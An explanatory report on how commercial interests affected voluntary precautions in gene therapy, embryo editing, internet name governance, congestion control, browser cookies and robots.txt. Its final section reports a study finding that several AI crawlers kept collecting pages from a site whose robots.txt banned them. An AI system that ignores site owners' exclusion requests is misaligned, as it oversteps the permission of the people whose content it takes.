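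The disease was too rare to attract much investment, which counts somewhat in Wilson's favour. The trial was also slow, taking almost two and a half years to treat 18 people. But Wilson saw the disease as an ideal test of a method for delivering genes to the liver, and that method could have been valuable for many other diseases. Success would also have made his scientific reputation, so the same decisions would have served a desire for either money or reputation.

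Commercial interest is easier to see in what researchers across the field kept from the NIH. The Guidelines required them to report every serious adverse event immediately. After Gelsinger's death, the agency asked about trials that used similar viruses, and researchers told it of 691 such events. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a news summary from the time, reported that the NIH had never seen 652 of them, so researchers had properly reported 39, or less than 6 percent. The agency later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

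These figures do not measure the harm that gene transfer did, because many volunteers were already dying and some of the illnesses and deaths would have happened anyway. At one medical centre, three of the first six participants died in a trial for terminally ill cancer patients, and the NIH had not heard that the centre had suspended the trial. But nobody could judge whether the treatment contributed to such deaths without knowing about them. The missing reports also weakened the case for relaxing oversight, though some of the events may have happened after the decisions of 1995 to 1997.

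Some researchers and companies had sent reports marked confidential. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) mentioned an investigator who asked the NIH and the RAC to keep a patient's death confidential. Companies have a commercial reason for such secrecy, and the RAC had objected to it two weeks before Gelsinger died. However, much of the silence may have come from unclear rules. Wilson wrote that there was confusion about what researchers had to report to the RAC, and the NIH and FDA did have different requirements.

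A working group that the NIH appointed after the death also blamed the loss of the veto. In NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the group said the change had probably given researchers the impression that the RAC's recommendations were unimportant. It noted that since 1997 doctors had been able to enrol patients before the RAC discussed a trial.

### What replaced the committee

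The Pennsylvania researchers faced harsher penalties than the NIH Guidelines alone allowed. In January 2000 the FDA shut down every trial at Wilson's institute. The Justice Department later sued, alleging false statements to the government. Under the 2005 settlements, in which nobody admitted wrongdoing, the university agreed to pay $517,496, according to Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death*. Children's National Medical Center, where one of Wilson's colleagues worked, agreed to pay $514,622. Wilson could not lead a trial regulated by the FDA until 2010.

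The RAC never recovered its veto. On the working group's advice, the NIH changed its rules so that researchers could not enrol patients until the committee had finished its review. In August 2018, the heads of the NIH and the FDA proposed ending the committee's review of individual trials, since gene therapy had become an established field with several approved products. The NIH made the change in April 2019. It also stopped collecting reports on each trial, renamed the committee and asked it to advise on new technologies in general.

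The law therefore covers most of what the RAC did. A company can't test a gene therapy on Americans without the FDA's permission, even if it takes no federal money, and the FDA can stop a trial, which the RAC never could. But the FDA must keep confidential much of what companies send it, and it does not normally debate the ethics of a trial in public. By the definitions used here, scientists' caution about individual patients became binding, but their commitment to openly discussing each new kind of experiment did not.

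### Editing embryos

The RAC's refusal to consider germ-line changes was easy to maintain while nobody could make them reliably. Private clinics had already shown how someone might get around it. From 1980 the US government in effect refused to fund research on in vitro fertilization, but clinics paid for it with patients' fees and donations. By 1997 Cook-Deegan had heard of a pregnancy in which doctors had used part of another woman's egg to avoid an inherited disease of the mitochondria, the cell's energy producers. A daughter would pass the change to her children, but the RAC's rule did not apply because the method used no recombinant DNA.

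CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit the embryo's main set of genes. In December 2015 scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss it. David Baltimore, who had kept human genetic engineering off the agenda at Asilomar, chaired the organizing committee. The organizers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness, and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos.

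In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of infected fathers. A third edited child was born in 2019. His work met neither of the summit's conditions. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* recounts that a Chinese court convicted him of "illegal medical practices" and sentenced him to three years in prison. The court found that he and two colleagues had been pursuing fame and profit, and it too did not separate the two motives. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

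Scientists disagreed about how to respond. The organizers of a second summit, which was taking place in Hong Kong when the news broke, condemned the experiment but said it was time to work out a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on making genetically modified children, but no international moratorium followed. The signatories included Paul Berg, who had led the call of 1974, and Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped to develop CRISPR and had each co-founded a company to use it.

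In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance represents companies, so part of an industry was asking for more restraint. But its members would give up little by waiting, because they mostly develop treatments that affect only the patient, and few if any planned to edit embryos for pregnancies. A scandal over edited babies could also damage their reputation.

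### The companies that want to try

Several start-ups plan, or once planned, to change the DNA of embryos, whereas other companies only test embryos and help parents choose among them.

| Company | Stated aim | Money | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio (California) | Preventing disease, and enhancing desirable traits | Early interest from investors | Closed in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics (New York) | Preventing serious inherited disease | Funders not named in press reports | Closed in March |
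| Preventive (San Francisco) | Preventing severe inherited disease | About $30 million | Doing laboratory research |
| Origin Genomics | Correcting inherited mutations | Funders not named in press reports | Newly founded |

Preventive is the best funded. Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as investors. Preventive's founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, has said the company is doing laboratory research and will publish its work. But *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that neither Preventive nor Manhattan Genomics had disclosed which diseases it would target. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping a promise to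 treat only severe disease.

Bootstrap Bio did not accept even that limit. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that the company intended its technology for desirable traits as well as disease. Its founder, Chase Denecke, said on a podcast quoted by NPR (2025) that it was not enough to promise people "we're just going to make you not sick". The presidential commission had warned in 1982 that the line between treatment and enhancement would be hard to maintain.

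Both companies that closed cited money and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. These problems had nothing to do with scientists' caution. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported that Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, attributed its closure to a dispute between the founders and started Origin Genomics at about the same time. Despite the closures, Undark (2026) describes an accelerating commercial push.

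Manhattan Genomics and Preventive have both suggested using newer editing tools that can change DNA without cutting both of its strands, which may cause fewer errors. This gives them a partial argument for revisiting the 2015 position, since it bears on the safety condition without settling it. That position also required broad public agreement, and the companies have no comparable evidence of it, so a pregnancy now would break with the 2015 position.

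In the United States the law is a stronger barrier than the scientists' statements. A company needs the FDA's permission to test an edited embryo in a pregnancy. Since December 2015, the month of the first summit, Congress has forbidden the agency to spend money considering such a request, so a company cannot lawfully get permission. Germany goes further and makes the procedure a crime.

An American company might still look for a country without such a law. In a 2024 post announcing Bootstrap Bio, Denecke mentioned that a venture capitalist had flown him to Honduras. Cline also went abroad, but the NIH could punish him because he and his university depended on its grants. A company funded by private investors has no such grants to lose. The American prohibition is also a clause in the FDA's annual budget, so it lapses unless Congress renews it.

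## What became of the engineers' control of internet names once they were worth money?

A gene therapy company could operate without NIH grants, but nobody could sell internet addresses without the master list that tells computers where each address leads. Until the late 1990s a few engineers controlled that list, and they had written down how its keepers should behave. They were also used to a network with almost no business on it, and that changed first.

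### The ban on business traffic

In the late 1980s a backbone funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) carried much of the long-distance traffic between American universities. The NSF reserved it for research and education. Partan (1992), in *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, circulated the policy then in force. It allowed researchers to announce a new product that was useful for research, but prohibited "advertising of any kind", paid consulting and the sale of tickets to sports events.

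The NSF banned commercial use of its backbone to keep companies from relying on a public subsidy, but it did not object to commerce elsewhere. The networks connected to the backbone wrote their own policies. Vermeer recounts that the NSF told its regional networks to look for commercial customers, who would help spread the costs, and deliberately encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks.

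The ban on commercial traffic loosened in practice before it ended. Until mid-1990, traffic on the NSF's backbone had to serve research or other scholarly purposes. The NSF then reworded the policy slightly. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalled that network providers were relieved and stopped asking new customers to state a research or educational purpose. Yet the policy's 1992 text still prohibited most for-profit use. That year Congress allowed the NSF to support networks that also carried commercial traffic, and in 1995 the agency shut the backbone down, leaving long-distance traffic to private companies.

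It is unclear whether anyone ever enforced the ban. In *Enforecment of NSFNET's Acceptable Use Policy*, Bärwolff (2009) asked an internet history mailing list whether any network had lost its access for breaking the policy, because the project's final report did not cover this. He wondered whether the policy had done more than make people feel constrained. In any case, the ban's main justification disappeared with the subsidy, so its end is poor evidence that commerce makes people less cautious. But the ban had also discouraged advertising, and nothing comparable replaced it.

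### The Green Card advertisement

On April 12, 1994, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married lawyers in Arizona, advertised their services to immigrants hoping to win a green card, or US residence permit, in a government lottery. They posted the ad to more than 5,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a public message system, regardless of subject. Usenet users customarily posted only messages relevant to a group and did not advertise.

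Readers sent so many complaints that the lawyers' internet provider repeatedly crashed, and the provider closed their account. Losing an account might have been a serious punishment on the old network, where a researcher cut off by a university had few alternatives and a reputation to protect. But Canter and Siegel only had to find another provider. They said the advertisement had brought in $100,000, and they wrote a book advising others to do the same.

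The custom against advertising eroded as people who had never agreed to it broke it. Money was not the only motive. Earlier that year someone had posted a personal message to more than a thousand lists through a college's connection. Wolff (1994), in *end of the world*, argued that this broke the NSF's ban on extensive private use, but added that the policy was "going away".

### Postel's trustees

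Computers on the internet find one another by number. At first each machine used a file that matched names to numbers. From 1974 the Stanford Research Institute kept the official copy, according to Living Internet. In the 1980s engineers replaced the file with the domain name system. To find latimes.com, a computer asks a root server which machines handle .com, then asks one of those about latimes.com. In the 1990s, 12 of the 13 root servers copied their information from the other, Root Server A. An ending missing from the root, as .shop was then, worked for almost no one, so whoever edited the root controlled which endings nearly everyone could use.

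Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, decided which endings internet names could have. He ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) under a government contract, but his authority came mostly from other engineers' trust in him. He had worked on the network since 1970, when he was a graduate student.

Postel (1994), in *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation*, wrote that domain managers were trustees with a duty to serve the community, and that concerns about "rights" and "ownership" were "inappropriate". Managers had to treat academic and commercial applicants equally and could not favour customers of a related business. If a manager persistently ran a domain badly, IANA could give it to someone else.

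The memo, known as RFC 1591, was a voluntary limit on the use of power over names, but it did not mention prices or forbid a trustee to make a profit. It stated that it was not an internet standard of any kind. Postel usually acted only when the competing parties agreed, or when a manager had "substantially mis-behaved".

### A monopoly on .com

The NSF paid a company, Network Solutions, to register names in .com, .org and .net. By the mid-1990s businesses were registering about 90 percent of new names, Postel recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*, and people asked why research money should pay for them. In September 1995 the NSF let Network Solutions charge $100 for the first two years of each name and $50 a year after that.

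The engineers were thus partly responsible for creating the business. Their complaint about the subsidy was reasonable, but introducing fees without competition gave Network Solutions a monopoly on .com, the most popular domain ending. In 2000 the security firm VeriSign agreed to buy the company for about $21 billion in shares.

In 1994 Postel thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone would create new top-level domains (endings such as .com) apart from country codes. By 1997 he and other engineers wanted seven new ones, including .shop and .web, to give Network Solutions competition. A committee that included trademark specialists proposed a single shared registry, or master list of names, that would be open to many competing registrars, the companies that sell names to the public. By early 1998, 88 registrars had joined the Council of Registrars (CORE) and were building the software.

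The US government published its own proposal, known as the Green Paper, at the end of January 1998. Ira Magaziner, President Bill Clinton's adviser on the internet, led the work on it. The proposal allowed for several competing registries instead of one. Postel told the *Los Angeles Times* that a plan would work only if essentially everyone agreed to it. He expected universities that ran root servers to follow IANA and government agencies to follow the government. He said of the servers at Network Solutions, "who knows where they come down?"

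### The week Postel moved the root

On January 28, 1998, Postel emailed root server operators, asking them to copy the root from a machine at his institute instead of Root Server A at Network Solutions. The data was identical, so users noticed nothing. Tech Monitor reported that five of the 12 other servers switched. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) put the number at eight.

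One veteran recalled in *Jon Postel's papers*, a 2025 email discussion, that an operator, probably the Army, had told Network Solutions about the request. The company complained to Magaziner, who telephoned Postel and his university's lawyers. On February 3 Postel told the operators to switch back. Becky Burr of the Commerce Department objected that he had acted "without consultation with the United States government", according to an Associated Press report quoted in Donelan's *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003). Postel replied in the *Los Angeles Times* that IANA had never asked the government about anything before, so it had not occurred to him to ask this time.

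Postel called it a test. People who knew him still disagree about whether it was:

- Dave Crocker, an engineer on the committee behind the 1997 plan, said Postel was preparing for the possibility that Network Solutions would "go rogue" and take the root with it. The company's federal contract was due to end on March 31.
- Carpenter (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*, remembered a demonstration that the root could move easily if operators trusted the person asking, and said Postel "was not the man to make power plays".
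- Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, considered it a political act. Postel's original email did not mention a test or a return to the old arrangement, and described "a small step" towards IANA publishing the root itself. Magaziner told Simon that Postel had suggested the word "test" to save face.

Simon has the better evidence, because the email was written before anyone had complained. He also points out that nobody has produced documents showing that Network Solutions was about to break away. Still, Postel may have wanted both a rehearsal and a transfer of power, and he had no commercial interest in either.

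The episode showed both the strength and the limits of the engineers' trust in one another. With one email, a man with no legal power over the operators persuaded at least five of them to stop copying from a company's server, but he gave way to the government within a week. Commerce mattered indirectly, because officials had paid little attention to the root until companies depended on it.

### From trust to contract

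In June 1998 the Commerce Department asked the private sector to form a nonprofit to take over Postel's work. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was incorporated in California on September 30. Postel, who was still working on its bylaws that week, died on October 16. The seven domains planned in 1997 never entered the root in the form the engineers intended.

ICANN's articles of incorporation repeated some of Postel's principles. ICANN was not to operate for anyone's private gain, and it had to work "for the benefit of the Internet community as a whole". The government kept a contract over the root functions until October 2016. Meanwhile, ICANN signed contracts with registries and registrars that a court could enforce, which Postel had lacked.

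For .com, these contracts made Postel's rule of equal treatment binding but did not preserve the idea of public service, and a company could still make a large profit from the domain. According to Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026), VeriSign must offer every accredited registrar the same price, and its contracts cap that price. Since November 1, 2026, the standard fee has been $10.97 a year for each name, up from $10.26.

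### The .org sale

The .org domain, by contrast, went to a nonprofit. In 2002 ICANN took bids to run it and chose the Internet Society, which internet pioneers had founded and which supports the IETF. The Society set up the nonprofit Public Interest Registry to manage .org. In 2018 the registry took in nearly $95 million and passed more than $48 million to the Society.

On November 13, 2019, the registry announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. This was a harder test of trusteeship than the sale of Network Solutions, because the seller came from the engineers' own community. The Society was to receive an endowment of about $1 billion. At a 5 percent return, that would produce $50 million a year, roughly what the registry already paid it, so the Society would have gained security but little extra income.

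The buyer's position was more worrying. The price was $1.13 billion, more than 20 times the registry's annual grants (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The sale would also have left the registry owing $360 million, about $34 for each of its 10.5 million names. To earn a good return, investors would have needed new services, lower costs or higher prices. Five months earlier, ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices, although more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and six people supported it.

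*Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020) lists the objectors to the sale, including ICANN's own committee for ordinary internet users, members of Congress, state charity officials, UN human rights experts and 824 nonprofits, among them the Girl Scouts and the American Bible Society. IPS News' *ICANN delays .org sale again after scathing letter from California AG* reports that ICANN's first chief executive, Michael Roberts, and first chair, Esther Dyson, called the sale "totally inappropriate". EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) reports that Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry, told the *Financial Times* that the secrecy was "a failure of process".

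Ethos and the registry offered to write promises into the .org contract. They would limit price increases until June 2027, two years before the contract ended. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) explain why the board distrusted some of their other assurances:

| Assurance | The board's objection |
|---|---|
| A Stewardship Council could veto changes to policies on censorship and users' data | The registry's own board would approve the council's members, so the owners could capture it |
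| Ethos planned to invest for ten years and had no current plan to take out spare cash | Nothing bound Ethos to the ten years, and investors might drain the registry of money |
| Forecasts showed that the registry could repay its debt | Forecasts are speculative, and the loan did nothing for .org's users |

The board also did not want to police these new promises. A nonprofit registry had its own reasons to serve its users, but ICANN would have to enforce the promises from outside.

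The office of California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised charities in the state, including ICANN. He subpoenaed ICANN on January 23, 2020. On April 15 he wrote that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and that he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. On April 30 the board refused to approve the sale. It had that power because the .org contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, though ICANN could not withhold approval unreasonably.

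The contract protected .org's users more firmly than Postel's memo had. Under the memo, IANA needed both organizations to agree to a transfer and the new one to understand its responsibilities, which Ethos would readily have promised. The memo also said that the main interested parties should accept a manager, but it gave them no way to enforce this.

The attorney general's influence is harder to judge. ICANN had been sending the registry detailed questions since December, and the board wrote that Becerra's letter supported its decision but did not determine it. But ICANN had repeatedly extended its deadline, and it refused only 15 days after a regulator with power over it had threatened to act. The year before, when it faced plenty of opposition but no such threat, it had lifted the price limits. The threat very probably made refusal easier, even if the board was already leaning that way.

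The board said its reasons for the refusal were specific to .org, denied making any judgement on for-profit registries or private equity, and left the registry free to apply again. The decision therefore did not establish that domains belong in nonprofit hands, though Ethos called it a "dangerous precedent" for the industry. The Internet Society, the trustee of .org, had been willing to sell. Trusteeship survived because users protested, a contract gave ICANN a veto, and a state official could hold ICANN to its charitable purpose.

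### ICANN in 2026

ICANN, the nonprofit that regulates internet names, has a financial interest in the growth of the market it oversees. Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein und gibt für das gTLD-Programm 39 Millionen Dollar* reports that ICANN took in $174.4 million in the year to June 2026 and held net assets of $574 million. One registry and one registrar, which the accounts do not name, supplied 38 percent of the revenue, and ICANN attributes much of the year's revenue growth to an increase in registered names.

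ICANN is also considering the largest expansion of the root since its 2012 round. On November 17, 2026, it confirmed 1,610 applications for new top-level domains, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. Of these, 864 came from North America, 16 from Africa, and 11 from Latin America and the Caribbean. CircleID's *After the Close* describes investors building portfolios of domains as the leading applicants.

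ICANN has kept some limits on profit. It has banned private settlements, in which rival applicants for the same domain ending could pay one another to withdraw. CircleID's *ICANN to Refund About $24,000 per Full-Fee New gTLD Application* reported in December that ICANN also plans to make that refund because evaluation should cost less than expected. Formal objections are now open, including on the grounds that a proposed domain would harm the public interest. ICANN's own accountability is weaker. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* notes that applicants have won rulings against ICANN without obtaining the domain they wanted.

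Postel's memo still guides decisions about who runs a country's domain. Many managers of country domains choose how much to pay ICANN, and together they gave $2.3 million last year. Germany's registry gave $130,000, as in earlier years, while Switzerland's contribution fell from $24,000 to $12,000.

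## Which precautions built into internet protocols survived commercial use?

ICANN could block the sale of .org because a contract gave it a veto. Engineers in and around the IETF wrote voluntary rules, not backed by any such contract, for how fast a computer sends data, which companies may track a reader across websites, and whether an AI company may copy a page whose owner objects. Companies later built businesses on software that was supposed to follow these rules.

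### Slowing down when the network is full

In October 1986 the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers send data in small blocks called packets. When packets arrive faster than a router can pass them on, it holds them in a queue and discards any that don't fit. Senders that got no reply treated the packet as lost and sent it again, often while the original was still waiting. The link filled with copies and almost nothing new got through, a failure engineers call congestion collapse.

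Van Jacobson of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Michael Karels of the University of California, Berkeley, rewrote the sending software so that a computer treats a lost packet as a signal to slow down. Each sender limits how many packets it has in transit at once, a limit called its window. A sender with a window of 20 packets halves it to 10 after a loss, then adds one packet per round trip, the time it takes to send a packet and get a reply. The window is back at 20 after ten round trips, or one second if each takes a tenth of a second.

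A sender that ignores the rule can take nearly all the capacity from one that follows it. Suppose two senders share a link that carries 20 packets per round trip, and each starts with a window of 10. Both add one packet per round trip, but only the one that follows the rule halves its window (rounding down) when the total exceeds 20.

| Round trips | Honest sender's window | Cheating sender's window |
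|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 18 |

If one of two senders sharing a link cheats, it takes nine tenths of the link in under a second. If both cheat, they flood the link and waste much of it on packets they have to resend. Two firms under a voluntary safety rule face the same dilemma.

Sally Floyd and Kevin Fall warned in 1999 that more and more traffic, such as streamed audio and video, did not slow down when the network was congested. They feared that it would crowd out traffic that did slow down and could bring back congestion collapse. They did not think voluntary restraint would be enough, and argued that routers should identify and restrict such senders. In 2002 Aditya Akella and colleagues analyzed what would happen if every sender were selfish. With older software, selfish senders would do little damage, because a sender that lost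 several packets at once stalled its own connection. Newer software recovered from losses more smoothly, so selfish senders would waste much of the network's capacity.

The collapse did not happen, although routers rarely did what Floyd and Fall proposed. Berkeley distributed the new code with its version of the Unix operating system, and many manufacturers copied it. The rule therefore reached most people as part of an operating system they had no reason to alter. Video companies largely moved to the same protocol as ordinary web pages, which slows down when the network is congested. Google kept congestion control when it designed a replacement protocol, QUIC, and so did the IETF when it standardized QUIC in 2021. Cheating also gains less than the table suggests when the congested link is a household's own connection, because the cheater then mostly takes capacity from their own family.

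### Loosening the rule

Today's rule for how much a sender slows down after losing packets is milder than the one from the 1980s. To fill a link that carries 10 billion bits per second with a round trip of a tenth of a second, a sender needs a window of about 83,000 packets. Under the old rule, it halves that window after a loss and then adds one packet per round trip, so it needs about 42,000 round trips, or 69 minutes, to recover. Academics in North Carolina designed an alternative called CUBIC, which cuts the window by only 30 percent and recovers faster. Linux made it the default in 2006, long before the IETF published it. The old rule left capacity unused on fast links, which was reason enough to revise the precaution without any commercial motive.

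TCP's initial window is the number of packets a sender transmits before it has any information about the network. The limit began at one packet and had risen to about four by 2002. In 2010 Google engineers proposed ten, after experiments in which web responses arrived about 10 percent sooner on average. Linux adopted ten in 2011, and the IETF published it as an experimental standard in 2013. Google produced evidence before the change was made, but it profits when pages load quickly, and the larger window was in wide use before the IETF had finished its review.

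Browsers got around the limit more simply, by opening more connections. The 1999 web standard advised them to open no more than two connections to a server at once. By about 2008 the main browsers were opening six, each with its own window. At ten packets per window, a server can send a browser 60 packets before any connection can detect whether the network is busy. The IETF dropped the advice in 2014. This looks more like erosion, though mild, since each connection still slows down after a packet loss.

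Google went further in 2016 with BBR, an algorithm that Van Jacobson helped design and that the company used for YouTube. Packet loss was an unreliable sign of congestion because routers with large memories let queues grow very long before any packet was lost, and some links lost packets for other reasons. BBR instead estimates how long a round trip takes without congestion and how fast the narrowest link delivers data, then sends at about that speed.

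BBR slows down when the link slows down, so it still protects against collapse. It is much less reliable at sharing a link fairly. In 2019 Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported that a single BBR connection competing with 16 conventional ones could take 40 percent of a link, leaving the others less than 4 percent each. An equal share would have been about 6 percent.

Google revised BBR twice in response to such findings. In simulations, *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024) still found unfair sharing between BBR and CUBIC connections, and among BBR connections, depending on round-trip times and queue sizes. The same year, Danesh Zeynali and colleagues tested the third version, from 2023, and found that it struggled to share fairly with CUBIC under a wide range of conditions.

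Some of this is a dispute about the rule's purpose. Equal shares per connection were never a very good measure of fairness, because anyone could get a bigger share by opening more connections. But Google gains speed when its connections take more than an equal share, while other companies' users get slower downloads and cannot tell why. Outsiders can at least test BBR against rival algorithms, because Google published its code.

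### The cookie rule that browsers ignored

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website sends to a browser, which returns it on the next visit. Lou Montulli designed cookies at Netscape in 1994 so that sites could remember things like the contents of a shopping basket. An IETF group led by David Kristol of Bell Labs, which had no stake in the result, began writing a standard in December 1995.

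In February 1996 the group noticed that cookies could let a company record what a person read across many websites, even if that person never knowingly visited the company's own. A news page may contain an advertisement that the browser fetches from another company's computer, and that company can send its own cookie, known as a third-party cookie. If the company places advertisements on thousands of sites, the browser sends the cookie back from each of them, along with the address of the page. Koen Holtman, a member of the group, had worked out the danger in theory, and the group was barely aware that advertising networks existed.

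*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997) required browsers to refuse third-party cookies. A browser could let users override the rule, but the option had to "default to 'off'", so tracking through these cookies would need the user's consent.

Advertising networks objected as soon as they noticed. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick told the group in March 1997 that the default amounted to a ban, because 99 percent of people would never change it. Others argued that small websites needed the income. The group replied that its rule still allowed advertisements and prevented only a business model based on tracking people. After 69 messages in a week, the chairman stopped the discussion. One participant proposed "certified cookies", under which an auditor would vouch for how a company used the data and users could decide in advance which uses to accept.

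Despite the standard, Netscape and Microsoft both kept accepting third-party cookies by default. Netscape added a setting that let users refuse them but left it off, even though its own engineer had co-written the standard. Microsoft had joined the discussions late and disliked the rule. A critic at a major vendor asked Kristol why he bothered, since the vendor would never support the standard.

Kristol thought Netscape and Microsoft mostly ignored the standard because they gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses that wanted targeted advertising. He also blamed the delay in publishing it. The group finished most of its work in seven months, but the IETF took another seven to publish the standard, and in that time advertising networks became common and Microsoft became a serious competitor to Netscape. The large vendors also mostly ignored a revised standard published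 in October 2000.

Merriman was right about defaults. In a 2001 study covering more than a billion page views, users rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies. The low rate is weak evidence that users didn't mind cookies, because few people knew what cookies did and many sites barely worked without them.

When reporters asked Kristol in 1997 whether anyone had abused third-party cookies, he said he knew of no case. In January 2000 there were reports that DoubleClick, which had merged with a company that kept records on consumers, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and meant to sell them. A federal investigation followed. Browser makers kept ignoring the precaution against third-party cookies while evidence of harm grew. "Eroded" is the closest of the five outcomes, although the main browsers never complied.

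### Safari, Firefox and Chrome

Apple's Safari, released in 2003, by default refused cookies from third parties that the user had not visited. Google got around this, and in 2012 agreed to pay $22.5 million over charges that it had misled Safari users about tracking. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in 2020. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers in 2019, and in 2022 it started keeping a separate set of cookies for each site, so that an advertiser cannot connect a person's visits to different sites. The IETF had already given up on a common rule, and its 2011 standard let each browser choose its own policy.

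Google promised in January 2020 to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser, within two years. It postponed the removal to 2023, then 2024, then 2025. In July 2024 it decided instead to ask users whether to allow the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped that plan.

Objections from Britain's competition authority delayed Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, a privacy measure. Google had a commercial reason to keep the cookies, because it earns money by placing advertisements on other companies' websites. But the regulator, which had been investigating the plan since 2021, feared that rival advertisers would lose their data while Google kept everything it learned from its search engine, YouTube and people signed in to its services. Removing the cookies might have made Google stronger. Antitrust law can similarly restrict competitors who want to police one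 another's safety promises.

### A file that asks robots to stay out

In 1993 and 1994, programs that automatically collect web pages, known as crawlers or robots, overwhelmed some servers with rapid requests. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how Martijn Koster, of the British software company Nexor, proposed that each website post a file called robots.txt listing the pages that crawlers should avoid. Members of a mailing list agreed on the format in June 1994, and their text described it as "not enforced by anybody".

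A website owner can use a robots.txt file to ask a particular crawler to keep out of some or all of the site, or use an asterisk to address every crawler. To ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay off the whole site, the owner writes one line naming it and another disallowing "/". The IETF made the format a standard in 2022, in a document that Koster wrote with three Google employees. By Google's count, about half a billion websites used it in 2019.

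Search engines mostly obeyed robots.txt and lost little by doing so. Site owners usually excluded pages that searchers would not want, and most were glad to let a search engine copy the rest because it sent them visitors. An owner who felt cheated could block the crawler's address. Google made an exception for its advertising services. The crawlers that check pages for those services ignore rules addressed to all robots and obey only rules that name them. Site owners who use the services may well want the visits, but a ban on all robots does not keep these crawlers out.

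AI companies wanted the text of websites, and a chatbot that answers a question from an article may leave the reader no reason to visit the site. Many websites began using robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out. OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, and the share of the 1,000 largest websites blocking it rose from 5 percent at launch to 35.7 percent a year later. The Data Provenance Initiative estimated that in the year to April 2024, restrictions came to cover about 5 percent of the text in three major training collections, and more than 25 percent of the text from the most important sites. An AI developer that obeyed robots.txt was therefore giving up some of the best training text.

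### Who obeys

In a controlled experiment at Duke University in early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025) posted four versions of robots.txt on one busy website for two weeks each. One version left the site almost entirely open, one asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, one allowed them into a single section and one banned them from everything. Under the full ban, a crawler scored 1 if it requested only robots.txt and close to 0 if it kept collecting pages.

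| Crawler | Company | Had promised to obey | Single section allowed | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.000 | 0.028 |

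The full ban separates most of the companies that had made a promise from those that had not. Apple's score is probably misleading. According to its documentation, Applebot follows a file's rules for Google's crawler if there are none for Apple's, and the university had exempted Google's crawler. OpenAI's low scores when one section was open are harder to explain. Its crawler may have been working from an old copy of the file, or another program may have been using its name. The researchers found some programs doing this. They could not test the largest search engines because the university exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Microsoft's.

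Anonymous programs did far worse. Browsers running without a screen, which scrapers commonly use, scored 0.011 under the full ban. In that experiment, 15 of the 47 crawlers never requested the file.

Since then the companies have shifted effort from training crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, towards fetchers, which retrieve a page when a chatbot needs it. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, training crawls fell by around 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetcher visits rose by around 33 percent. The figures come from TollBit, which sells content licences and bot monitoring and so benefits when publishers worry about bots.

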